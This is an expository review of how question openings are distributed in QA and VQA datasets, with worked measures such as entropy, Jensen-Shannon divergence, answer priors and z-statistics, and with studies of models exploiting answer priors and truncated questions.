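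ANTIQUE is a useful contrast because crowdworkers did not write its questions. Hashemi and colleagues took 2,626 questions from Yahoo! Answers, a website where people ask other users questions, and paid workers only to judge the answers. "How" begins 38% of the questions and "why" 36%, and their chart of the 40 most common trigrams includes "how do i", "how can i" and "why do you". The people asking wanted to know something, yet most of their questions still begin with one of two words. Much of this is due to selection, since the researchers wanted questions that need an explanation and excluded those with a short factual answer. A skewed distribution therefore does not prove that paid writers were saving effort.

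Dataset papers still include a chart of question openings. *VisionTrap* (2025) is a set of questions about images, including images of impossible objects such as animals fused with machines. It groups questions by their first two words and reports more varied openings for ordinary images than for the fused objects. *SUPERGLASSES* (2026), which covers questions to an assistant in a pair of smart glasses, has a chart whose branches include "what is", "how many" and "where is".

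*A Video-grounded Dialogue Dataset and Metric for Event-driven Activities* (Imrattanatrai, Asada and colleagues, 2025) charts the first three words of its questions and, separately, of its answers. Six workers, in pairs, held 3,000 conversations about simulated videos of a man doing household tasks. One worker asked questions and the other, who could see the video, answered. Many questions begin with "how long", "how many" or "how does". The researchers had shown the workers example questions about time, quantity and explanation and asked them to cover as many types as possible, so this variety partly reflects the instructions. The answers most often start with "he", as in "he goes to", followed by "yes, he did" and "no, he didn't". Such a narrow set of answer openings is unsurprising with six writers and one man in every video, but few papers include a chart that would show it.

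### Turning the picture into numbers

Two people can look at the same pair of ring charts and disagree about which is more varied. Three measures make the comparison exact.

Coverage is the share of questions that begin with one of the k most common openings. If p₁ is the largest share, p₂ the next largest and so on:

C(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

Coverage is easy to explain but depends on k, and it ignores how the remaining questions are spread out. Entropy takes account of every opening:

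H(P) = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a dataset's question openings, measured in bits, is 0 if all questions begin the same way. It reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of different openings, if all of them are equally common. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common openings that would have the same entropy.

Neither measure says whether two datasets use the same openings. If one dataset relied on "what is the" and another relied just as heavily on "how did he", they could have identical coverage and entropy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two distributions, P and Q, opening by opening. It uses their average, M, in which each opening has the mean of its two shares:

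JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)], where M = ½ (P + Q)

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 bit if they have no opening in common.

Suppose that dataset A and dataset B both have only four openings. In A their shares are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and in B each has a share of 0.25:

| Opening | Share in A | Share in B | Average | Contribution to the divergence (bits) |
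|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what is the" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.054 |
| "how many people" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.002 |
| "who was the" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.024 |
| "when did the" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.024 |

The two most common openings cover 80% of A and 50% of B. The entropy of A is

H(A) = 0.60 × 0.737 + 0.20 × 2.322 + 0.10 × 3.322 + 0.10 × 3.322 ≈ 1.57 bits

and that of B is log₂ 4 = 2.00 bits. A is about as varied as a dataset with three equally common openings, since 2 to the power of 1.57 is 2.97. The average distribution has an entropy of 1.889 bits, so

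JSD(A, B) = 1.889 − ½ (1.571 + 2.000) ≈ 0.103 bits

The last column of the table splits this total by opening. *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015) uses the same split to find the words behind changes in English fiction. For each opening, with average share mᵢ, the contribution is

½ [pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / mᵢ) + qᵢ log₂ (qᵢ / mᵢ)]

Here "what is the" accounts for about half of the difference between A and B. An opening that occurs in only one dataset contributes, in bits, half its share of that dataset's questions. If "did" began 8% of one dataset's questions and none of the other's, it would add 0.04 bits. Listing these contributions for CoQA and SQuAD would show how much of the difference comes from "did", "was" and "is", and how much would remain without the yes/no questions. Readers cannot judge these amounts by eye from two rings.

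All three measures depend on sample size. Entropy cannot exceed log₂ of the number of questions, which is 11.4 bits for ANTIQUE's 2,626 questions and 17.0 bits for CoQA's 127,000. Small samples also make the divergence too large, because two random draws from the same dataset never match exactly.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, show how to check how much of a difference between datasets could be due to sample size. They compared 1,851 model-written questions about a university faculty with 322 questions from its students, counting topics, such as timetables or internships, rather than openings, and found a divergence of 0.203 bits. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 165 model-written questions and compared each with the full model-written set. The average divergence was 0.016 bits, and 95% of the samples fell between 0.007 and 0.031. The gap between the model and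 the students was therefore far larger than chance would produce.

Repeating the calculation on random halves of the same dataset is more important for openings than it was for topics. Kucia and Gawlik had about 18 topic categories, and a sample of 165 questions already covered 93% of those in the model-written set. But the number of source documents that the questions drew on kept rising until they had included all 1,851 questions. First words probably behave like topics, since there are few of them, and trigrams more like documents. A divergence between trigram distributions may therefore mean little without this check.

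A simpler measure is the percentage of questions that start with a rare first word, meaning one shared by fewer than 5% of questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* reports 27.88% for the blind people's questions and 13.4% for a random sample of 40,000 questions from VQA 2.0, a later version of the VQA dataset. Yet the same paper notes that people often asked just "What is this?" A dataset can have both many unusual openings and a very common one, so it helps to report coverage as well.

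### Openings in model-written questions

If many crowdworkers now use chatbots, it would be useful to know whether models' questions begin differently from people's. *AGENT-CQ*, which compared clarifying questions from models and crowdworkers, is one of the few studies to look at openings directly. Its program found the main question word, then checked the words after it, so "what specific" and "what kind of" were counted separately from other "what" questions. It also recognised longer openings such as "are you looking for".

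The wording of the prompts could affect such a count. Both main prompts in *AGENT-CQ* told the model to find out about "the user's specific information need", and a model might copy the word "specific" from them, much as Quoref's workers seem to have copied "What is the name" from their examples. The crowdworkers had written their questions for an earlier dataset under different instructions, so the comparison cannot show how much of any difference comes from the prompt and how much from using a model instead of people.

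*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) presents a count of words as a count of openings. The paper compares 51 real search queries with 31 from two language models, GPT-4 and T5. It reports that real queries are much more likely to begin with "what", but its figures, 7.14% for real queries and 3.75% for model-written ones, are shares of all the words in the queries, not just the first words. The model-written queries are also longer, at about 8.6 words against 5.8, which lowers the share of any single word.

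Dividing by the number of queries narrows the gap between the datasets. "What" occurs 21 times in 51 real queries and 10 times in 31 model-written ones, so it can begin at most 41% of the real queries and 32% of the model-written ones. With so few queries, a nine-point difference could easily be chance. The difference may be larger for "how", which occurs 13 times in the real queries and 3 times in the model-written ones, but these counts are also small.

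The clearest finding in Kucia and Gawlik's study is that the model wrote longer and more complete questions than the students did, averaging 15.7 words against 6.8. A typical model-written question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", whereas students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?" A program that counts trigrams would have to drop "Timetable?" and would record "session end date" as an opening, although it is the whole question. The two sets of questions also came from different situations. The students were answering a survey about what they had recently needed to know, and people writing questions for a dataset would probably have used full sentences.

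Other studies measure how similar whole questions are, and their results differ. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) compared every pair of questions within three sets about products and found that crowdworkers' questions were less alike than those written by GPT and Llama models. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found that most models' questions were about as varied as people's, although GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models, wrote less varied ones. Both used scores that reflect meaning as well as wording, so neither settles whether models reuse the same first words more than people do. Questions can share an opening but have different subjects, as in "What is the name of the river?" and "What is the name of the king?", or mean the same thing but open differently, as in "When was she born?" and "What is her date of birth?"

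### Differences that openings do not show

In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) read the questions for 50 random passages from each dataset (between 300 and 700 questions per dataset) and labelled what they asked for and how they related to the text.

His figures support the view that CoQA's free-form answers matter less than its yes/no questions. Setting aside the answers yes, no and unknown, a program that could only copy spans from the passage could reach an F1 of 97.8 on CoQA, because most free-form answers only add a word to a span or change the form of a word in it. Yes/no questions were almost equally common in CoQA (21.4%) and QuAC (21.1%). Both datasets must therefore contain many questions that begin with words like "did" and "was", and a chart of first words might show little difference between the datasets.

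The conversations themselves are quite different in CoQA and QuAC. In CoQA, 72.0% of questions ask for more detail about the current topic and 21.6% move to another one. In QuAC, where the questioner cannot see the text, the figures are 55.3% and 35.4%. CoQA's questions also touch on 63.3% of the sentences in a passage, compared with 28.4% in QuAC. Counting the first three words of each question can miss these differences, because "Where did he go?" could ask for detail or change the subject, depending on the question before it.

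Openings are equally poor evidence of whether a question has an answer. About half of the SQuAD 2.0 questions in the sample and about a fifth of those in QuAC had no answer, but for different reasons. In QuAC, 71.2% of the unanswerable questions asked for something that the text could plausibly have included but did not, compared with only 16.1% in SQuAD 2.0. Another 21.3% of the unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions assumed something false, such as "When is the correlation positive?" about a passage stating that the correlation is strictly negative, and 21.3% were nonsensical combinations of terms. Yatskar also found that 10.9% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions marked as unanswerable did have an answer. An answerable question could also begin with "when is the", so a count of openings would not distinguish between these cases.

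Yatskar then tested how far a model trained on one dataset could answer questions from another. He used BiDAF++, a 2018 model that selects a span from the text. These are its F1 scores:

| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on CoQA | Tested on QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 70.5 | 67.6 | 60.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | – | 41.4 | 34.3 |
| CoQA | 38.1 | – | 31.2 |
| QuAC | 25.4 | 29.1 | – |

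Scores fell sharply in every case. CoQA and QuAC both have yes/no questions and follow-ups, so their openings should be more alike than those of CoQA and SQuAD 2.0. Yet the model did better on CoQA after training on SQuAD 2.0 than after training on QuAC. This may be because the question writers for SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA could see the passage, so their wording may relate to it in similar ways. Training on one dataset still helped somewhat if the model then trained on the other. For example, starting with CoQA raised the score on SQuAD 2.0 from 70.5 to 72.5.

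A count of openings also leaves out the answers. Dataset B in the worked example has the highest entropy that four openings allow, but if every opening had only one answer, such as "two" for "how many people", a model could get every question right from the first three words. In dataset A, 60% of the questions begin with "what is the", but if those questions had 100 equally common answers, a model given only the opening would get 1% of them right on average.

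## Testing whether an opening predicts the answer

To find out whether a model could exploit an opening, a researcher has to count the answers that follow it. The question-type prior is the distribution of answers among questions with the same opening:

p(answer | opening) = (questions with both the opening and the answer) / (questions with the opening)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes/no questions, and all of them begin in one of two ways, A or B:

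| Opening | Questions | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 260 | 140 | 65% |
| B | 600 | 240 | 360 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

A program that always answers "yes" is right on 500 questions, or 50%. A program that answers "yes" after A and "no" after B is right on 260 + 360 = 620, or 62%, without reading past the opening. For any number of openings and answers, this strategy scores

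Σ p(opening) × [largest p(answer | opening)] = 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.62

If half the questions with each opening had the answer "yes", a chart of openings would look the same, but guessing the answer from the opening would score only 50%.

The formula gives inflated scores if the researcher computes the priors and tests them on the same questions. An opening that occurs only once always "predicts" its own answer, so a dataset where every question began differently would score 100%. Many three-word openings are rare, so the priors should come from the training questions and the score from the test questions.

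### Pointwise mutual information and the z-statistic

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often an opening and an answer occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(opening, answer) = log₂ [ p(opening, answer) / (p(opening) × p(answer)) ] = log₂ [ p(answer | opening) / p(answer) ]

The pointwise mutual information between an opening and an answer is 0 if the answer is exactly as common after the opening as in the whole dataset. For opening A and "yes" it is log₂(0.65 / 0.50) = 0.38 bits, and for opening B and "yes" it is log₂(0.40 / 0.50) = −0.32 bits.

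PMI doesn't reflect how many questions a percentage is based on. An opening that occurs in only one question, with the answer "yes", has a PMI of 1 bit, far above A's. Gururangan and colleagues, who used PMI to find words in SNLI that predict the label, dealt with this by first adding 100 to every count. In the example, that would reduce the PMI of the single-question opening to less than 0.01 bits and A's to 0.26 bits. But 100 is arbitrary, and a different number could change the ranking.

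Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test instead. If an answer follows an opening in a share p̂ of n questions, and the expected share is p₀, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀ (1 − p₀) / n )

The z-statistic is the distance between the two shares, measured in standard errors. With two possible answers, p₀ is 0.5, so for the "yes" answers in the example

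z(A) = (0.65 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / 400) = 0.15 / 0.025 = 6.0

z(B) = (0.40 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / 600) = −0.10 / 0.0204 = −4.9

Someone who tests thousands of features will find some high values by chance, so the threshold has to rise with the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues divided a significance level of 1% by the number of different words in SNLI (28,000), which puts the threshold at about 5. A's link with "yes" would pass, but B's link with "no" (z = 4.9) would just miss. With only two openings, the threshold is about 2.6 and both pass easily.

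A high z is strong evidence that a link exists, but the link may still be weak. The table compares A with two other imaginary openings in a dataset where half of all answers are "yes":

| Opening | Questions | Share of "yes" | PMI with "yes" (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 65% | 0.38 | 6.0 |
| Occurs once | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Very common, slightly skewed | 10,000 | 52.5% | 0.07 | 5.0 |

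PMI ranks the opening that occurs only once first, although a single question cannot establish a pattern. The very common opening has a z-score close to A's, but a model that used it would gain only 2.5 points over guessing on those questions. To measure how much a prior helps, researchers therefore also need the score from answering from the opening alone.

The result also depends on p₀. If 60% of all answers in a dataset were "yes", a test with p₀ = 50% would flag most of the common openings, even if none of them had a higher share of "yes" answers than the rest. This may partly explain why Gardner and colleagues found that many words in the questions of BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, go with "yes" significantly more than half the time. Eisenstein notes that one can instead compare with the overall distribution of answers.

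In SNLI, the test picked out many ordinary words that PMI ranks low because they are only weakly linked to a label. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral sentences, and "there" had the highest for entailment. To see whether models had learned such links, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model's average probability for each label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. A single word is an odd input for a model trained on sentence pairs, so the experiment may not show how much these words matter in a full sentence.

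### Whether a single feature should predict the answer

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should by itself give any information about the answer. They call such tasks competency problems. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also be sarcastic or negated, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. A model that uses this link has learned something about how often reviewers use the word, which is different from learning how words combine to express a verdict. On this view, a surplus of "yes" answers after any opening is an artifact.

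They also offer a simple model of how such links arise. Imagine that a worker thinks of equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions with opening A, but discards each "no" question with probability r and thinks of another question. For every "yes" question that survives, 1 − r "no" questions do, so

p("yes" | A) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

A worker who discarded 46% of the "no" questions would produce the 65% in the example. Collecting more questions from the same worker would leave the share at 65%, while z would rise from 3 with 100 questions to 6 with 400 and 12 with 1,600. Hiring more workers reduces the imbalance if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they all got the same habit from the instructions.

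Eisenstein objects that the definition treats harmless and harmful links alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" tend to appear in good reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the verdict, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail with reviewers who prefer sushi, whereas it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" negatively. Under the definition, a link between "not" and contradiction is also an artifact, although Joshi and colleagues count "not" among the words a model needs.

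Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question whether removing every such link would work. In their toy example, a model learns from four phrases, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the four phrases, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on, but a dataset with every combination balanced would have nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that models should have default answers. For example, someone who asks who the president of the United States is, without giving a year or naming a television series, wants the current one.

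These objections are convincing for language in general. It is right to expect a number after "how many" and a date or a time after "when". Whether it is a fault to expect one particular number depends on what the test is for. "Yellow" is a sensible default answer to "What color is the banana?" But if the question comes with a photograph and is supposed to test whether a model can see, a model that answers "yellow" without using the photograph has not shown that it can, even though real bananas are usually yellow.

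### The priors in visual question answering

Questions about images are a good place to study priors, because the question stays the same while the picture, which should decide the answer, can change. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found strong priors in the original VQA dataset:

| Opening | Most common answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a clock" | "yes" | 98% |
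| "Do you see a" | "yes" | 87% |
| "Is the man standing" | "no" | 69% |
| "What sport is" | "tennis" | 41% |
| "How many" | "2" | 39% |

Some of these figures arise because workers could see the photograph while writing their questions. A worker would ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only if there was one. Other priors come from the choice of photographs. If a collection has a lot of tennis in it, "tennis" will be a common answer whoever writes the questions.

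A program can earn a sizeable score from answer priors alone. On the original dataset, a program that always answered "yes" scored 27.4%. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) report 35.1% in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* for a program that gave the most common training answer for each opening. A model given the whole question but no image scored 48.2%, and the winner of a 2016 competition, which was also given the image, scored 61.0%.

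Much of the eight-point gain from using openings comes from giving the right type of answer. "Yes" is never a sensible reply to "how many", but the program that answered by opening scored 31.9% on questions with numerical answers. It scored only 8.9% on questions with other kinds of answers, such as objects and colours.

Goyal and colleagues created VQA v2 to weaken the priors. They showed workers a question from the original dataset, its answer and 24 images similar to the original one. The workers had to pick an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the question was "What is the woman doing?", for example, the new image also had to show a woman. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. A model that receives only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it will be wrong on at least one.

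The pairing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers said that none of the 24 images was suitable, often because the object was too small or the required answer too unusual, as with a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9%, the second group of workers gave the same answer for the new image as for the original. Even so, the answers became more varied. The average entropy of the answers to each type of question rose by 56%.

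Goyal and colleagues found that models trained on the original dataset did worse on the new one. The competition winner's score fell from 60.4% to 54.2% overall, and from 81.2% to 70.4% on yes/no questions. Another model gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of the pairs when trained on the original data, and in 49.4% when trained on the new data. The two images in a pair look alike, so some of these errors may come from missing a small difference rather than from relying on a prior.

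On VQA v2, answering by opening still scores about eight points higher than always answering "yes" (32.1% against 24.0%). The gain can persist because a "how many" question still calls for a number after pairing, and "2" can remain the most common number. The change is larger on yes/no questions, where the score from answering by opening falls from 71.3% to 64.4%.

### Reversing the priors between training and test

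In VQA v2, the training and test questions still have similar answer priors, so a model can learn them in training and use them to answer test questions. To remove that advantage, Agrawal and colleagues created VQA-CP ("Changing Priors"), which divides the same questions and images so that the priors differ between training and test.

They first pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by opening and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if the answer to both was "white", but into different groups if the dog was black and the plate white. They then assigned each whole group to either training or test, until about a third of the questions were in the test set. A combination such as "What color is the" and "white" could therefore appear in only one of the two. They also tried to make training cover the words and answers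 needed for the test. In the version based on VQA v2, it covered about 99% of the question words and 96% of the answers. In the version based on the original VQA, the most common answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

Every model that Agrawal and colleagues tried scored far lower after retraining on the new split (scores in %):

| Model | All questions, VQA v2 | All questions, VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no questions, VQA v2 | Yes/no questions, VQA-CP v2 |
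|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the opening | 32.1 | 8.8 | 64.4 | 19.4 |
| Question only, no image | 43.0 | 16.0 | 68.0 | 35.1 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6 | 27.5 | 73.4 | 38.9 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0 | 25.0 | 68.9 | 38.4 |
| 2016 competition winner | 59.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 | 41.0 |

The score in the first row should be zero, since no opening has the same answer in training and test. It is a little higher because the ten people who answered each question sometimes disagreed, and a minority answer earns some credit.

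The other rows are good evidence that the models relied on priors even when they had the image as input. But the competition winner's 23-point fall does not mean that 23 points of its original score came from priors. On VQA-CP, relying on a prior leads a model to wrong answers, so it scores lower than it would with no prior. The competition winner scored 41.0% on yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%.

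### How methods exploited the reversal

Researchers then designed methods specifically for VQA-CP, and scores rose. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that many of these methods succeeded because of how the dataset was split. An answer that is common after an opening in training tends to be rare after it in the test, and vice versa. A method that learns to avoid each opening's common training answers will therefore score well without getting any better at interpreting images.

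They demonstrated this with a program that ignores the image and guesses at random. For each opening, it counts how often each answer appears in the training data, then picks an answer with probability proportional to 1 divided by its count. If "yes" followed an opening 90 times and "no" 10 times, it answers "no" 90% of the time. The program scored 83.3% on the yes/no questions in VQA-CP v2 and 49.3% on the number questions. The best scores among the published methods they compared were 72.8% and 31.1%.

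Another trick was to take an ordinary trained model and forbid it to give its favourite answer. A third method resembled published ones more closely. During training, it also showed the model each question with a random image and penalised it for favouring the correct answer, on the grounds that it had no visual evidence for it. Teney and colleagues tested all of these on the VQA-CP test set and on 8,000 questions they had held out from the training set, where the priors had not changed (scores in %):

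| Method | Yes/no, held-out questions | Yes/no, test set | Objects, colours etc., held-out questions | Objects, colours etc., test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 79.5 | 43.0 | 55.7 | 44.0 |
| Reversed random guessing | 55.4 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary model without its favourite answer | 44.1 | 82.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Training with random images, strong penalty | 64.2 | 83.9 | 50.5 | 44.2 |

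With the strong penalty, the random-image method scored 55.4% on the whole test set, higher than every published method in the comparison. Nearly all of its gain came from yes/no and number questions, and it did worse on the held-out questions. A weaker penalty raised the test score on other types of question from 44.0% to 46.0%, which looks more like a real, if small, improvement, though it lowered the held-out score by about two points.

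Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose their settings, which could unintentionally favour methods that reverse the priors. They also checked that their methods still worked under ordinary conditions by retraining on VQA v2, where the priors are weaker and reversing them lowers accuracy less. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model both on questions whose priors match the training data and on questions whose priors differ. They also recommend focusing on questions that don't have a yes/no or number answer, because these are much harder to guess.

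Their criticism applies to the methods built for VQA-CP. It does not undermine the original finding, because the models in Agrawal and colleagues' first experiment predated the new split and could not exploit it.

### A text dataset with weak priors

Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether question words predict answers in *DROP*, their dataset of questions that require arithmetic and sorting. Their program found the three most common answers for each question word in the training set and gave all three as its answer to any test question with that word. For "when", these were "quarter", "end" and "October", since many of the passages are about American football games. The program's F1 score on the test set was 1.44 out of 100. A trained model given only the question scored 8.59, and one given only the passage scored 2.26. BERT, given both, scored 32.70, and people scored 96.42.

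Dua and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that DROP has few biases. Since most of its questions follow a single "how many" pattern, DROP would be a good example of a dataset whose openings are very repetitive but of little use for guessing the answers.

But the tests were not very sensitive. The first program used a single word, so it could not distinguish "how many yards" from "how many touchdowns", which surely have different typical answers. It also gave three answers when nearly all the questions have one, which lowers its score even when one of the three is right. Two thirds of DROP's answers are numbers, but the question-only model could only copy words from the question, so it could not output "2" for "How many touchdowns" unless the question contained a 2. Some of its 8.59 points probably came from questions that name the options, such as "Where did Charles travel to first, Castile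 or Barcelona?" A fairer test would give the most common single answer for each three-word opening, including numbers.

### Priors in recent image and video benchmarks

Strong answer priors also occur in newer benchmarks, including some whose questions come from templates instead of crowdworkers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*: VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos, and CV-Bench, which tests basic visual skills. More than half the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2", compared with 39% after "how many" in the original VQA. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. Against an even chance, the figure for books gives a z of 7.0, though this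 assumes the questions are independent, and some may share an image. A program that fills in templates from a set of scenes will reproduce whatever is common in them, so such patterns can arise without any worker's phrasing habits.

On VSI-Bench, using the typical answers for each type of task scores 34.0%. To find less obvious patterns, Brown and colleagues divided the test questions into five parts and trained a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and answers of four. They then tested it on the fifth without any images, and repeated this until they had tested every part. They also tested the same model without training it on the benchmark, to see how much it already knew:

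| Benchmark | Score before training (%) | Score after training (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple-choice questions | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gain measures what a model can learn from regularities in the benchmark. This method found no such regularities in MMMU, whose questions require specialist knowledge. Yet GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, presumably because it knew the subjects. A high score without images therefore does not by itself show that a dataset has strong priors.

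The same caution applies to video. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the questions and answer options from three benchmarks. On VideoMME, where random guessing scores 25%, GPT-5 scored 48.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40 to 60% of the questions in such benchmarks from the text, but this includes lucky guesses. If both models guessed at random whenever they could not work out the answer, GPT-5 worked out about 31% of the VideoMME questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 44%. Many of the paper's examples also rely on general knowledge rather than on one answer being common. For example, a model asked where someone is pouring cooking oil can choose "into the wok" because the other options are the sink, the floor and the counter.

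Breaking scores down by question type can show which questions a model can answer without the source material. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about videos of dementia care, one model scored 83.6% without seeing any of the video. It scored 100% on questions about clinical safety, which it could answer from medical knowledge, and 94% on questions about a person's attributes, because the question itself named the attribute. It scored 50%, the same as guessing, on questions about whether the caregiver had responded appropriately. By contrast, in *EGOSTREAM* (2026), a benchmark about memory for first-person video, a model that saw only the text scored close to chance in every category except social questions, where it scored 34.6%.

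Benchmark builders who use such tests to screen questions have to allow for guessing. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images to find questions that did not need the images. It set a higher threshold for removing multiple-choice and counting questions, since models often get these right by luck or from prior expectations about the answer.

Models also have their own priors over answers. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), which studies images that conflict with common sense, measured these by asking a model the question with a blank image and recording the probability it gave each option. This is the model's p(answer | question), and it can differ from the prior in the dataset. A model may give "yellow" a high probability as the colour of a banana even if every banana in the test set is green. For some questions, the model already favoured the answer that was meant to be surprising, so a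 correct answer was no evidence that it had used the image.

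## How much a model can answer from the first words of a question

"When" questions in SQuAD and similar reading datasets, unlike many questions about images, have so many different answers that guessing the most common date is almost never right. But a model that also has the passage only needs to choose among the dates in it, and there may be just one.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, give an example from SQuAD's article on the 2015 film *Spectre*. The question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage mentions that hackers targeted the company in November 2014 and contains no other date. The word "when" calls for a date, so a model can answer "November 2014" without the other nine words. When Sugawara and colleagues cut the question to "When", the model they tested gave this answer.

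Answering a "when" question with any date in the passage stops being reliable once the passage contains a second date. A model that picks at random among m candidates of the right type has a 1/m chance of being right, so if half the passages had one date and half had four, it would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% on "when" questions. This score can't be calculated from a chart of question openings or a table of answer priors, because it depends on how many candidates each passage contains. Researchers test for the shortcut by cutting questions short and checking how many a model still gets right.

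### Questions cut to four, two and one words

Sugawara and colleagues tested trained models on 12 datasets, giving them the whole passage but only the first four, two or one words of each test question. For seven of the datasets they used BiDAF, a forerunner of the BiDAF++ model in Yatskar's comparison. The table gives F1 scores, except for MS MARCO and NarrativeQA, where people had written answers in their own words. For those two, the researchers used ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the reference answer. The table leaves out AddSent, a version of SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the passages.

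| Dataset | Source of the questions | Full question | First 4 words | First 2 words | First word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers who saw the passage | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers who saw a headline and summary | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz questions | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| NarrativeQA | People who read a plot summary | 43.7 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
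| MS MARCO | Search-engine queries | 36.4 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| QAngaroo | Entries in a knowledge base | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |

SQuAD's questions average about 12 words. BiDAF kept 58% of its F1 score when given only the first four words of each question, and 19% when given only the first. Because F1 gives partial credit, Sugawara and colleagues also counted the questions on which the model scored at least 0.5. With only the first two words, it reached that threshold on 22.4% of SQuAD questions and 29.7% of NewsQA questions.

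The model's performance on QAngaroo hardly changes when it sees only the start of a question, because the first item already specifies what kind of answer to look for. In a typical question, "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", that item asks for a country but doesn't identify the person. The model still did almost as well without the name.

The other five datasets are multiple-choice, and Sugawara and colleagues tested them with a different model, the Gated-Attention Reader. On RACE, a set of English exam questions, its accuracy was 42.7% with the full question and 36.4% with only the first word, where guessing scores 25%. On MCScript, which has two options per question, the figures were 75.5% and 70.9%. Knowing the type of answer can't explain these results, since the wrong options are usually of the right type too. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the wrong options appear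 less often in the passage than the right one, or not at all.

On MCTest, a set of questions about children's stories, the model did slightly better with one word (34.9%) than with the whole question (34.3%). An earlier model had scored 43.2%, so this result may be due more to the model than to MCTest.

### Easy and hard subsets

A second heuristic uses the rest of the question. Sugawara and colleagues removed common words such as "the", reduced the remaining words to their stems, and found the sentence in each passage that shared the most words with the question. In SQuAD, where passages average about five sentences, this sentence contained the answer 76.3% of the time. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. In MCTest, RACE and MCScript, accuracy was slightly lower when the answer was in the sentence with the most shared words.

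They then combined the two heuristics. A question counted as hard if the model scored zero on it when given only its first two words and the answer was not in the sentence most similar to it. All other questions counted as easy. Only 15.7% of SQuAD's questions were hard, and F1 on them was 45.2, compared with 77.2 on the whole dataset.

Part of this drop is built into the method, because the hard subset contains only questions that the same model already got wrong with less information. A model whose answers barely depend on the rest of the question will repeat its mistakes when it gets the full version. The effect is clear in the multiple-choice results, where accuracy on the hard subset was 4.3% for MCTest and 28.7% for MCScript, well below the 25% and 50% expected from guessing.

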